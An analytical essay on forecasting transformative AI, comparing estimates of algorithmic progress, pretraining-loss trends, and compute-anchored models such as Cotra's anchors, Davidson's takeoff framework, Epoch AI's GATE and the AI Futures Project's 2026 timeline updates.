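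Three well-known estimates of algorithmic progress in language models agree closely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists Epoch AI's halving every eight months, Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and a figure of about threefold a year from Gundlach and colleagues. These correspond to halving times of six to eight months. The agreement may be partly luck, because Epoch AI's figure is for training compute, while Gundlach and colleagues started from the prices of open models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware.

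Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gain directly by training small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 1e19 FLOP, six years of better data had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12, and six years of better model design the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so their combined factor is about 44, or 1.9 a year. Threefold progress every year would have given a factor of 730 over the same period.

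The gap may exist because public recipes are worse than those of the leading companies, but a gap would also appear if algorithmic gains grow with scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. Using only part of a network for each token might save 10% of the compute in a run of 1e20 FLOP, but make a run of 1e25 FLOP four times as efficient. Patel and Han also think better model design helped mainly by making large runs possible, because it prevented failures that don't occur in small runs. Better data, however, may matter less at large scale, because a big network also has room for mediocre text.

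The size of such a gain depends on how a company measures it. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and one with 3e25 in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would take 1e26 FLOP, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company used the new methods at the old scale of 1e25 FLOP, the old methods might need 2.5e25 to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times. Davidson has heard rumours of tenfold gains a year and guesses that companies calculate them in the first way, which would inflate them. He expects the inflation to be small because companies probably measure progress every few months.

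Scale-dependent gains pose little problem for a forecast in which compute keeps growing, because the larger runs will produce them. But these gains also mean that compute and algorithms aren't independent. If compute growth slowed, measured algorithmic progress would slow too, and Cotra's method of multiplying two separate trends would be too optimistic.

The gains from reasoning probably depend on scale too, because a weak base model solves too few problems to learn much from reinforcement learning. Nobody could have measured those gains by training GPT-2 to reason.

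### One jump or a steeper slope?

A constant multiplier raises capability once without changing how fast it grows afterwards, while a technique that developers can keep extending also makes the trend steeper. For a forecast ten years ahead, the slope matters far more than the initial jump.

Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of AI ability and found one in three of them, around the time that reasoning models appeared. The reasoning models had both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. The exception was WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had done little reinforcement learning for such restricted conditions, which may be why. It also warns that reasoning and non-reasoning models can't be cleanly separated, because several changes came within a few months of each other, including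 more inference compute and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

The faster trend may have started at different times at different companies. In a 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist tracks each company's best models separately on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, but Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025. Many people credited Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents that help with AI research, but nostalgebraist asks whether it was the same speed-up from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had seen earlier. If so, each company moved to a faster trend once, and the whole field did not accelerate twice.

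Open models let researchers separate the effects of pretraining from those of everything after it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured how well each one's base model predicted new text. He fitted the capability index as the sum of a term for base model quality and a term for release date. With base model quality held fixed, the index rose 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the rate for the best open models (confidence interval 35% to 75%).

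This gives some support to the multiplier. The simple sum should fit well if later training added about the same amount to weak and strong base models, and it explained 90% of the variation. But the release date stands in for everything outside pretraining, including longer answers, so better reinforcement learning contributed at most half of the progress. Ivanov also doubts that the result would carry over to closed models, especially if developers could no longer improve their base models.

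Such a yearly gain fits into the framework as a faster algorithmic trend, but extrapolating it is harder to justify. The trend Cotra used was based on seven years of data, while Ivanov's covers 18 months in which developers were scaling up reinforcement learning from a very low level.

### A kink or a paradigm shift?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2021 that a change of method would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. According to Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky didn't trust the anchors and expected some discovery that no adjustment for algorithmic progress could capture. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 and many people could by 1920, but it would be odd to call the difference an improvement in engine efficiency. Yudkowsky also argued that AI would come well before 2050, either because deep learning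 would succeed quickly or because researchers would find something better before it did.

In February 2026, Alexander concluded that no such discovery had happened. He counts two kinks in the history of AI, one around 2010 in the size of training runs and one around 2024 in time horizons, when reasoning models arrived. He considers the second too small to explain an error of some 20 years in a forecast that spans a dozen orders of magnitude. He thinks the forecast went wrong on the rate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra had assumed was about 30% a year and Epoch AI put at 200%, or threefold. With all the trends combined, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while the forecasts had expected 3.6-fold. When John Crox put the newer figures into a successor to Cotra's model, its forecast date moved to 2030.

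The figure of 3.6 is a little confusing, because Alexander also gives it as the actual growth of physical compute. Cotra's trends for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5-fold a year. With either number, algorithms account for more than half of the error. Over five years, growing 3.6-fold a year multiplies the total by about 600, while growing 10.7-fold a year multiplies it by about 140,000.

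The threefold rate also matches Epoch AI's estimate from language models before o1 existed. Cotra's trend was therefore already much too slow without any contribution from reasoning, which is good evidence for Alexander's view. The blogger nostalgebraist criticized the trend at the time for resting on one study of image recognition, and Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model.

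A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that reasoning was the kind of change Yudkowsky had described. Each earlier GPT generation took about 100 times more training compute than the one before. GPT-5 probably took at most about ten times more than GPT-4, yet progress continued. The relation between training compute and ability, which Cotra's forecast relied on, had changed.

Epoch AI's estimate fits this account surprisingly well, since ten times more compute and a tenfold gain from reasoning multiply to the usual factor of 100. But the same arithmetic lets Alexander treat reasoning as algorithmic progress, because the gain can replace the missing compute. The disagreement is then mostly about whether the gain was a one-off. A single tenfold gain equals about two and a half years of progress on Cotra's trends, much less than the error in her date. A lasting doubling of the slope would be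 a far larger correction, and Alexander does not address it when he describes a kink.

The critic's other objection, which doesn't depend on reasoning models, is that multiplying rough guesses gives a meaningless answer if one of them has no connection to reality. Averaging several such answers doesn't fix the problem. The method works when each guess is wrong by a factor of two or so, because the errors partly cancel, and five such guesses typically give an answer within a factor of about five. The critic's example of a bad guess is the evolution anchor, in which nematode worms account for most of the computation although their brains had little to do with how people evolved.

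Alexander argues that the extreme anchors cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the median date. The critic sees no reason to trust the middle of a range when the same procedure produces absurd extremes. That is a fair criticism of a precise median, but it is weaker against Karnofsky, who uses the anchors as an upper bound, because an upper bound can be absurdly high and still be correct.

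The success of the corrected model also doesn't prove much yet. No AI system has made the economy grow ten times faster, so we can only compare Cotra's date with what forecasters now expect. Correcting one input after the fact also makes it easy to reach the expected answer. Yudkowsky was right that progress would be faster than the forecast implied, but his argument, at least in Alexander's summary, includes no rate of progress that could replace Cotra's.

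### Had pretraining stalled?

Ord expected gains from training compute to fade soon, but this depended on his 2025 premise that pretraining had stalled. Outsiders could not check that premise until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published a record of how well the company's base models predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed text prediction performance as a shared measure for pacing AI development.

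The measure is log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities a model gave to the tokens that actually came next in a text. Lower is better. OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own code, which the models had not seen in training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. GPT-4 typically gave the right token a probability of 40%, and the later model gave it 47%.

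In METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other fits give an acceleration of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

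Ord's premise was close to the truth for OpenAI when he wrote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, so bigger training runs still lowered the loss when OpenAI paid for them. Anthropic's own curve, published in December, shows that its loss had kept falling before 2026. The stall was therefore OpenAI's rather than a limit of scaling up training, and it ended within months of Ord's essay.

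The acceleration may not last. In a comment on *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If the steep fall reflects this catching up, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future than either line. From GPT-4 in 2023 to a loss of 0.76 in 2026, the loss fell by an average of roughly 0.04 a year, about twice the earlier rate and a quarter of the later one.

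Ord himself suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, partly because developers now train their models on more code. OpenAI admits that its text sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's objection, and Ivanov's results count against the part about code, since he found much the same trend in loss on code, web pages and other text. But he studied open models, so he could not test OpenAI's sample.

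The record doesn't include training FLOP, the most important number for a compute-anchored forecast. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP in place of dates. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall came from bigger training runs and how much from better methods.

### When loss and ability come apart

Reinforcement learning barely shows up in the loss figures. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, that pretraining loss "does not depend on the second stage of training". The table gives OpenAI's loss figures beside scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

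| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss stayed almost the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

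These figures allow a rough check on whether conventional pretraining could have matched o3. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, a conventional model would need a loss of about 0.84 to gain 22 points, and OpenAI's base models have since reached losses below 0.8. More pretraining might well have eventually matched the early reasoning models on a broad index, in which case the equation for m would have a solution. However, this extrapolates from a single pair of models.

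But m depends on how ability is measured. OpenAI says that writing a chain of thought does not lower a model's perplexity, so reasoning is equivalent to no extra compute when ability is measured by loss. On GPQA Diamond, it is equivalent to about nine times more compute. A better pretraining method improves both measures. "Effective compute" wrongly treats the two kinds of improvement as interchangeable.

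Epoch AI's index also kept rising without improvements in the base models. On the index's own scale, OpenAI's best score rose from 147 for o3 in April 2025 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December, about 12 points a year, during the long stretch when OpenAI's loss was flat. When the loss began to fall several times faster in 2026, neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's showed a matching break.

According to Techkoll, METR's researchers offered a possible explanation in a December research note. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use many output tokens. On this account, OpenAI improved the second ability but not the first, though the balance between them may have shifted since. METR reviews its notes less thoroughly than its reports. If the hypothesis is right, a forecaster needs two quantities to describe a model's progress, but Cotra's formula has only one.

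Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark about OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not solve this problem. The anchors are an attempt at a similar prediction, using training compute instead of loss, and knowing how fast compute grows does not help with that prediction.

### Today's training runs and the anchors

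Companies rarely publish the size of their training runs, but in December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released that year took less than 1e26 FLOP each, and many took far less. These included models that advanced the frontier (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). It is unclear whether the figure includes reinforcement learning.

Cotra's lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor, has a median of 1e28 FLOP, and the short-horizon anchor has a median of 1e31. A training run of 1e26 FLOP is 100 times smaller than the first median and 100,000 times smaller than the second. But the anchors are for 2020 methods, so a fair comparison multiplies the run's compute by a factor for six years of algorithmic progress, and the dispute is about the size of that factor.

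| Assumed algorithmic progress | Gain over six years | A run of 1e26 FLOP in 2020 terms | Compared with the short-horizon median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's trend, 1.3-fold a year | 5 | 5e26 | 20,000 times too small |
| Patel and Han's small models | 44 | 4e27 | 2,300 times too small |
| Threefold a year | 730 | 7e28 | 140 times too small |
| Threefold a year, plus a tenfold gain from reasoning | 7,300 | 7e29 | 14 times too small |
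| Tenfold a year, as rumoured | 1 million | 1e32 | 10 times larger |

On the usual estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, the best current models have already passed the lifetime anchor and are about two orders of magnitude of effective compute short of the next one. Adding the gain from reasoning narrows that gap to about one order of magnitude, which would take about a year to close if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year.

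On this reading, the anchors look reasonable and algorithms improved more than Cotra expected. Alexander takes this view and says the anchors match both how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it seems to have left to go.

The other reading is that the anchors were too high. Current models use thousands of times fewer FLOP per subjective second than Cotra's central value, yet one of them has produced groundbreaking mathematics. Her reasons for discounting the lifetime anchor have also weakened. One was that machine learning is inefficient, which was more convincing when models needed many examples to learn a task. Another was that nobody had built a transformative model by 2020, but companies did not yet know how to teach models to reason with reinforcement learning.

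The two readings are hard to tell apart because a transformative model becomes possible when m × C reaches the threshold T, or

**C = T / m**

If somebody builds such a model with 1e27 FLOP, the result fits a threshold of 1e31 FLOP and a gain of 10,000 just as well as a threshold of 1e28 FLOP and a gain of 10. The run's result can't show which pair is right. Finding out would require measuring the gain, m, separately by training a large model with 2020 methods. Patel and Han measured it, but with runs ten million times smaller than 1e26 FLOP, where gains that depend on scale hardly show.

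The choice still affects the forecast. Suppose two people agree that effective compute has to grow another 100-fold and that physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year. One believes that algorithms improve threefold a year and expects to wait just under two years. The other believes that the anchors were too high and that algorithms improve at Cotra's rate of 1.3-fold a year, and expects to wait three. The difference grows if spending on compute slows down, because the second forecast depends mostly on growth in physical compute.

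Alexander also tries to narrow down the anchors with METR's time horizons. He considers the anchor based on seconds ruled out because AIs can already do tasks that take people hours but are not yet transformative. This confuses METR's time horizon with the effective horizon length of training, so success at day-long tasks does not rule out the short-horizon anchor. A run well past 1e31 FLOP in 2020 terms that still fell short of a transformative model would count against that anchor. Only the rumoured rate of tenfold a year would put current runs that high.

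## How can forecasting models count reinforcement learning and inference?

A forecaster can include reasoning models in a compute-anchored forecast by counting their gains as extra compute, letting inference meet part of the training requirement, or no longer deriving that requirement from the brain. Each approach appears in published forecasting models, and the dates they predict differ partly because they count different things.

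### One threshold, more effective compute

The smallest change to Cotra's method keeps her threshold and treats reasoning as a better algorithm. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, extended the method to estimate how quickly AI would go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it. The full *Takeoff speeds report* measures training runs in "2020-FLOP", the compute that developers would have needed for the same abilities with 2020 methods:

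**2020-FLOP = spending on training × FLOP per dollar × software multiplier**

A forecaster can include reinforcement learning in the spending and the remaining gain from reasoning in the software multiplier, leaving the compute threshold unchanged. Davidson set that threshold at 1e36 FLOP, one order of magnitude above the median he took from Cotra, because he expected a system that can do all cognitive work to be harder to build than a transformative one.

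In a worked example, Davidson starts from a weaker system that needs 1e30. He supposes that spending grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year, and hardware and software at 40% each. The combined rate is 110%, so the million-fold increase to 1e36 takes about 13 years. A one-off tenfold gain from reasoning along the way would cut this to about ten and a half years. If reasoning instead doubled the growth rate of software to 80%, the increase would take about nine years.

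This method needs only one new number, but it assumes the number holds for all tasks, whereas Epoch AI's estimates of the gain from reasoning ranged from 1 to 100. The equation also ignores the extra compute that longer reasoning uses.

Davidson's model, with its original settings, gave 2040 for human-level AI. With newer data on compute and algorithms, the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). This shift does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because compute had grown and algorithms had improved faster than Davidson expected.

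### A threshold for training and running

Davidson's model also accounts for the compute needed to run AI. AI can "perform" a task once someone has trained a system to do it, but it can "fully automate" the task only when there is enough compute to replace everyone who does it. If AI could perform half of all cognitive tasks but the world had only enough compute to run one copy, it would replace almost no one.

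In 2023 the runtime requirement hardly affected the date. Davidson estimated that running as much computation as a brain performs cost about $10 an hour. In most of his simulations, within two years of training the first human-level system, there was enough hardware to run 10 billion of them. He warned that this would not hold if the training requirement turned out to be low, which is more likely when inference can replace some of the training.

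Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation inspired by Davidson's, expresses the exchange in one equation:

**C_total = C_T × ι^(1/s)**

C_T is the effective compute of the largest training run. ι (iota) is how many times more inference compute the system uses on a task than the minimum, and s is the exchange rate between inference and training. At a rate of 2, a model trained with 1e30 FLOP and given 100 times more inference compute is as capable as one trained with 1e31 FLOP. Epoch AI based its defaults, a rate of 2 and a maximum ι of 100,000, on the estimates by Villalobos and Atkinson. With these defaults, extra inference is equivalent to at most 316 times more training compute.

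A single threshold and a combined one can give very different answers. In the earlier case, the requirement is 1e31 FLOP and the training run is worth 7e28 in 2020 terms, which is too small by a factor of 137. Assume also that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year and that reasoning brings a tenfold gain. If that gain is split equally between better training and longer answers, the training part is worth a factor of 3.2.

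| Method | Years until the system is possible | Extra inference per task at that point | Years until it needs no extra inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gain from reasoning | 2.1 | None | 2.1 |
| Single threshold, tenfold gain | 1.1 | Not counted | Not counted |
| Inference can replace a factor of 10 in training | 0.6 | 100 times | 1.6 |
| Inference can replace a factor of 316 (*GATE*'s default) | Already possible | 1,900 times | 1.6 |

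The combined threshold gives a period instead of the single threshold's one date. The period starts when somebody could build the system and ends when running it takes no extra compute. With *GATE*'s defaults, it has already begun, but the system would now need 1,900 times the usual inference compute, which might make it too expensive for anyone to use. That multiple would fall to about 16 after a year, because each tenfold increase in effective training compute reduces it a hundredfold.

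For work that is hard to check, the row with a factor of 10 fits the evidence best. In that row, the first system arrives half a year before the date given by the single threshold, and a system that needs no extra inference arrives half a year after that date.

### One budget for training and use

*GATE* also takes account of where the inference compute comes from. Each year the world has a limited amount of effective compute, C. The amount that goes into training, D, and the amounts that run AI on each task, C_i, have to fit within it:

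**D + ΣC_i ≤ C**

An imaginary planner divides the compute to give people as much consumption as possible over time. Training lets AI do more tasks and makes difficult ones cheaper, while inference runs more "digital workers", each of which does the work of one person. With Epoch AI's default settings, the compute to run one for a year is

**R_i = max(1, A_i / C_T)^s × 10^(15 + 9i)**

The index i runs from 0 for the easiest task to 1 for the hardest, and A_i is the training compute at which task i needs no extra inference. If the largest training run used only a tenth of A_i, each digital worker needs 100 times more inference compute to do task i.

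The equation implies that inference helps much more at the beginning of automation than at the end. By default, AI starts to automate new tasks at about 4e30 FLOP and can do everything at about 3e36. With the maximum amount of inference, training runs 316 times smaller are enough. A digital worker would then need about $800 of hardware at early-2025 prices for the easiest new tasks and $100 billion for the hardest. Better hardware and software would lower both figures before training runs became that large, but the planner would still have far more reason to rely on inference for the easy tasks.

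At its current growth rate, effective compute takes about 2.4 years to grow by a factor of 316, so inference could bring forward any date in the model by at most that long. The effect on full automation would be smaller, because the planner buys extra inference only where the result is worth the cost. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, human-level AI arrives in 2034 on *GATE*'s median settings.

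That date may be too late because *GATE* may leave out five years of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI took its threshold of about 3e36 FLOP from Cotra, who estimated the compute required with 2020 methods, but *GATE* counts improvements in algorithms only from 2025. Unless the threshold already allows for the progress in between, the model starts too far from it. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the missing progress is a factor of about 240, nearly as large as the maximum benefit from inference.

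Reinforcement learning has no term of its own in *GATE*. Epoch AI lists it among the phases of a continuous training process, so a FLOP of it counts the same as a FLOP of pretraining. Experiments don't use any of the compute budget either. Research enters the model as money, which makes hardware and software better. A forecaster could add experiments, E, to the budget:

**D + E + ΣC_i ≤ C**

Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. If experiments took nine tenths of the compute that *GATE* assigns to training, the largest run would be ten times smaller, which would delay runs of a given size by about a year at current growth rates.

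### Measured ability in place of the brain

The AI Futures Project dropped the brain-based threshold. In presenting its December 2025 model, it argued that benchmark results had become better evidence of how far AI still has to go than comparisons with the brain. The forecasters start from METR's time horizons, the length of task an AI can complete, and guess what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's entire coding staff, a system they call an Automated Coder. They use the past relation between horizons and effective compute to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. They then simulate when a company will reach that level, allowing for growth in its compute and staff and for AI's help with research.

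This approach needs no separate parameters for reinforcement learning and inference, because the measured horizons already reflect their effects. It also avoids having to estimate how many FLOP of pretraining one FLOP of reinforcement learning is worth.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, published runs that show how much the reasoning era changes the forecast date for the Automated Coder. In his main version, the horizon trend speeds up over time and the date is 2029. With a plain exponential trend, it is 2034. If the exponential trend uses the doubling time of about four months seen since companies began scaling up reinforcement learning, the date is 2030, four years earlier than with the plain exponential trend, although Kokotajlo was unsure whether he should have left the other settings unchanged.

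He also suspected that the faster trend would not last once reinforcement learning made up most of training compute. Even so, his median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The main objection to extrapolating horizons is that forecasters have no independent way to choose the endpoint. The AI Futures Project admitted this in 2025. One of its experts gave an 80% range of 16 to 4,000 hours for the horizon an AI would need to match the best human coders. The top of that range is 250 times the bottom, a gap of eight doublings, which would take 2.7 years at four months per doubling or 4.6 years at seven. Eli Lifland, another forecaster at the project, gave a range extending to 1,200 years because he thought a horizon of centuries on METR's tasks might correspond to only a few months in real work. Cotra's anchors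 do not depend on a guess about what a benchmark score means, although they span 13 orders of magnitude.

The forecasters responded by looking for measures with a clearer endpoint. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said that their preferred measure was now coding uplift, u, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. They assume that u − 1 grows exponentially with a doubling time of d, so the wait is

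**d × log₂((u_end − 1) / (u_now − 1))**

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that it would be about 20 with an Automated Coder, and that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months. At that rate, the wait is 21 months, until spring 2028. The endpoint is less arbitrary than a time horizon because it is closer to the definition of the milestone. But the starting point is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. The wait would be 33 months with a starting uplift of 1.2 and 13 months with a starting uplift of 4.

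The update also extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo was struck that horizons, uplift and revenue gave him almost the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the parameters for all three. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but may still have been biased towards their existing views.

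The model still uses effective compute. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each order of magnitude of effective compute adds a fixed number of points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Any improvement from reasoning that raises the index counts as better software, just as it does with a single threshold. The project changed where the threshold comes from but still assumes that one number can describe progress. It concedes that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

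### Uncertain parameters and double counting

A model with more terms for reasoning describes the process better but depends on more numbers that nobody has measured well. Epoch AI lets users of *GATE* vary the exchange rate from 1 to 4 and the maximum inference multiple from 1,000 to 10 million. Across these settings, inference can replace a factor of 6 to 10 million in training compute. At current growth rates, the difference equals about six years of growth.

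Modellers can reply that leaving out a parameter also involves a guess. A forecast without an exchange rate between training and inference assumes that extra inference can't replace any training, which is certainly wrong. The AI Futures Project argues that readers of an explicit model can at least see which guesses produce the result and substitute their own. This is a good reason to use such models to compare scenarios, but a weaker reason to be confident in a median date.

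Separating the causes of progress doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast either. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd based a forecast on four drivers: pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference compute and agent scaffolds. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that all four kept working, as he had expected, but that his figures for the end of 2026 were too low.

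Extra terms also make it easier to count a gain twice. The tenfold gain in the earlier example includes the benefit of longer answers. If a forecaster counted all of it and then let inference replace another factor of ten, the total would be 100 instead of 32. The extra half an order of magnitude would make the forecast date about six months earlier.

*GATE*'s maximum inference multiple can cause a similar mistake. Its baseline is a small model trained on an unusually large amount of data to minimize the compute needed to run it. One of the five orders of magnitude in the maximum comes from giving up this reduction in inference compute. A model that was never trained this way has only the other four, so inference can replace at most a factor of 100 in training compute, not 316.

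The estimate that algorithms improve threefold each year predates o1, so a forecaster can add a separate gain from reasoning to it. But a trend fitted to models released since 2024 already includes that gain, and adding it again would count it twice.

The AI Futures Project found a related error in its own model. It had assumed that current progress was as fast as it would be without AI's help, although AI was already contributing to research. It therefore underestimated how much effective compute had grown for each increase in time horizons. The simulation then included AI's help when it projected future growth, which made the forecast too early. The project corrected this in August 2026. Forecasters can avoid such errors by measuring each gain with the others held fixed, as Ord did with answer length.

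### The update of November 2026

Three months later, the project's forecasts moved much further. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) names a METR report on Anthropic as the biggest reason. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of this acceleration. The forecasters estimated from these figures that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in August, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4%.

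They used several methods to forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", which they define roughly as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could not use both.

| What the forecasters extrapolate | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| The increase in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
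| How far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| The research speed-up from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| The full model, using only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The date from the full model is the least secure. It moved later when the forecasters also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

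Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence concerns only AI research. An AI that excels at research might still lack the data to master other kinds of work, and a faster pace at Anthropic is weak evidence of how soon it would get that data. This objection applies mainly to the forecast for virtually all tasks.

Tadepalli also thinks extra compute for experiments is a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, AI's own contribution may be smaller than 1.7, and progress would depend more on how fast companies can add hardware. A forecaster would need to count experiment compute separately to tell these explanations apart.

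The methods in the November update define their endpoint by the performance of human researchers, and none uses a biological anchor such as the amount of computation in the brain. Training compute remains an input to the full model, alongside experiments, staff and the work that AI does. In most of the December 2025 simulations, better software contributed more to progress towards human-level AI than larger training runs did.
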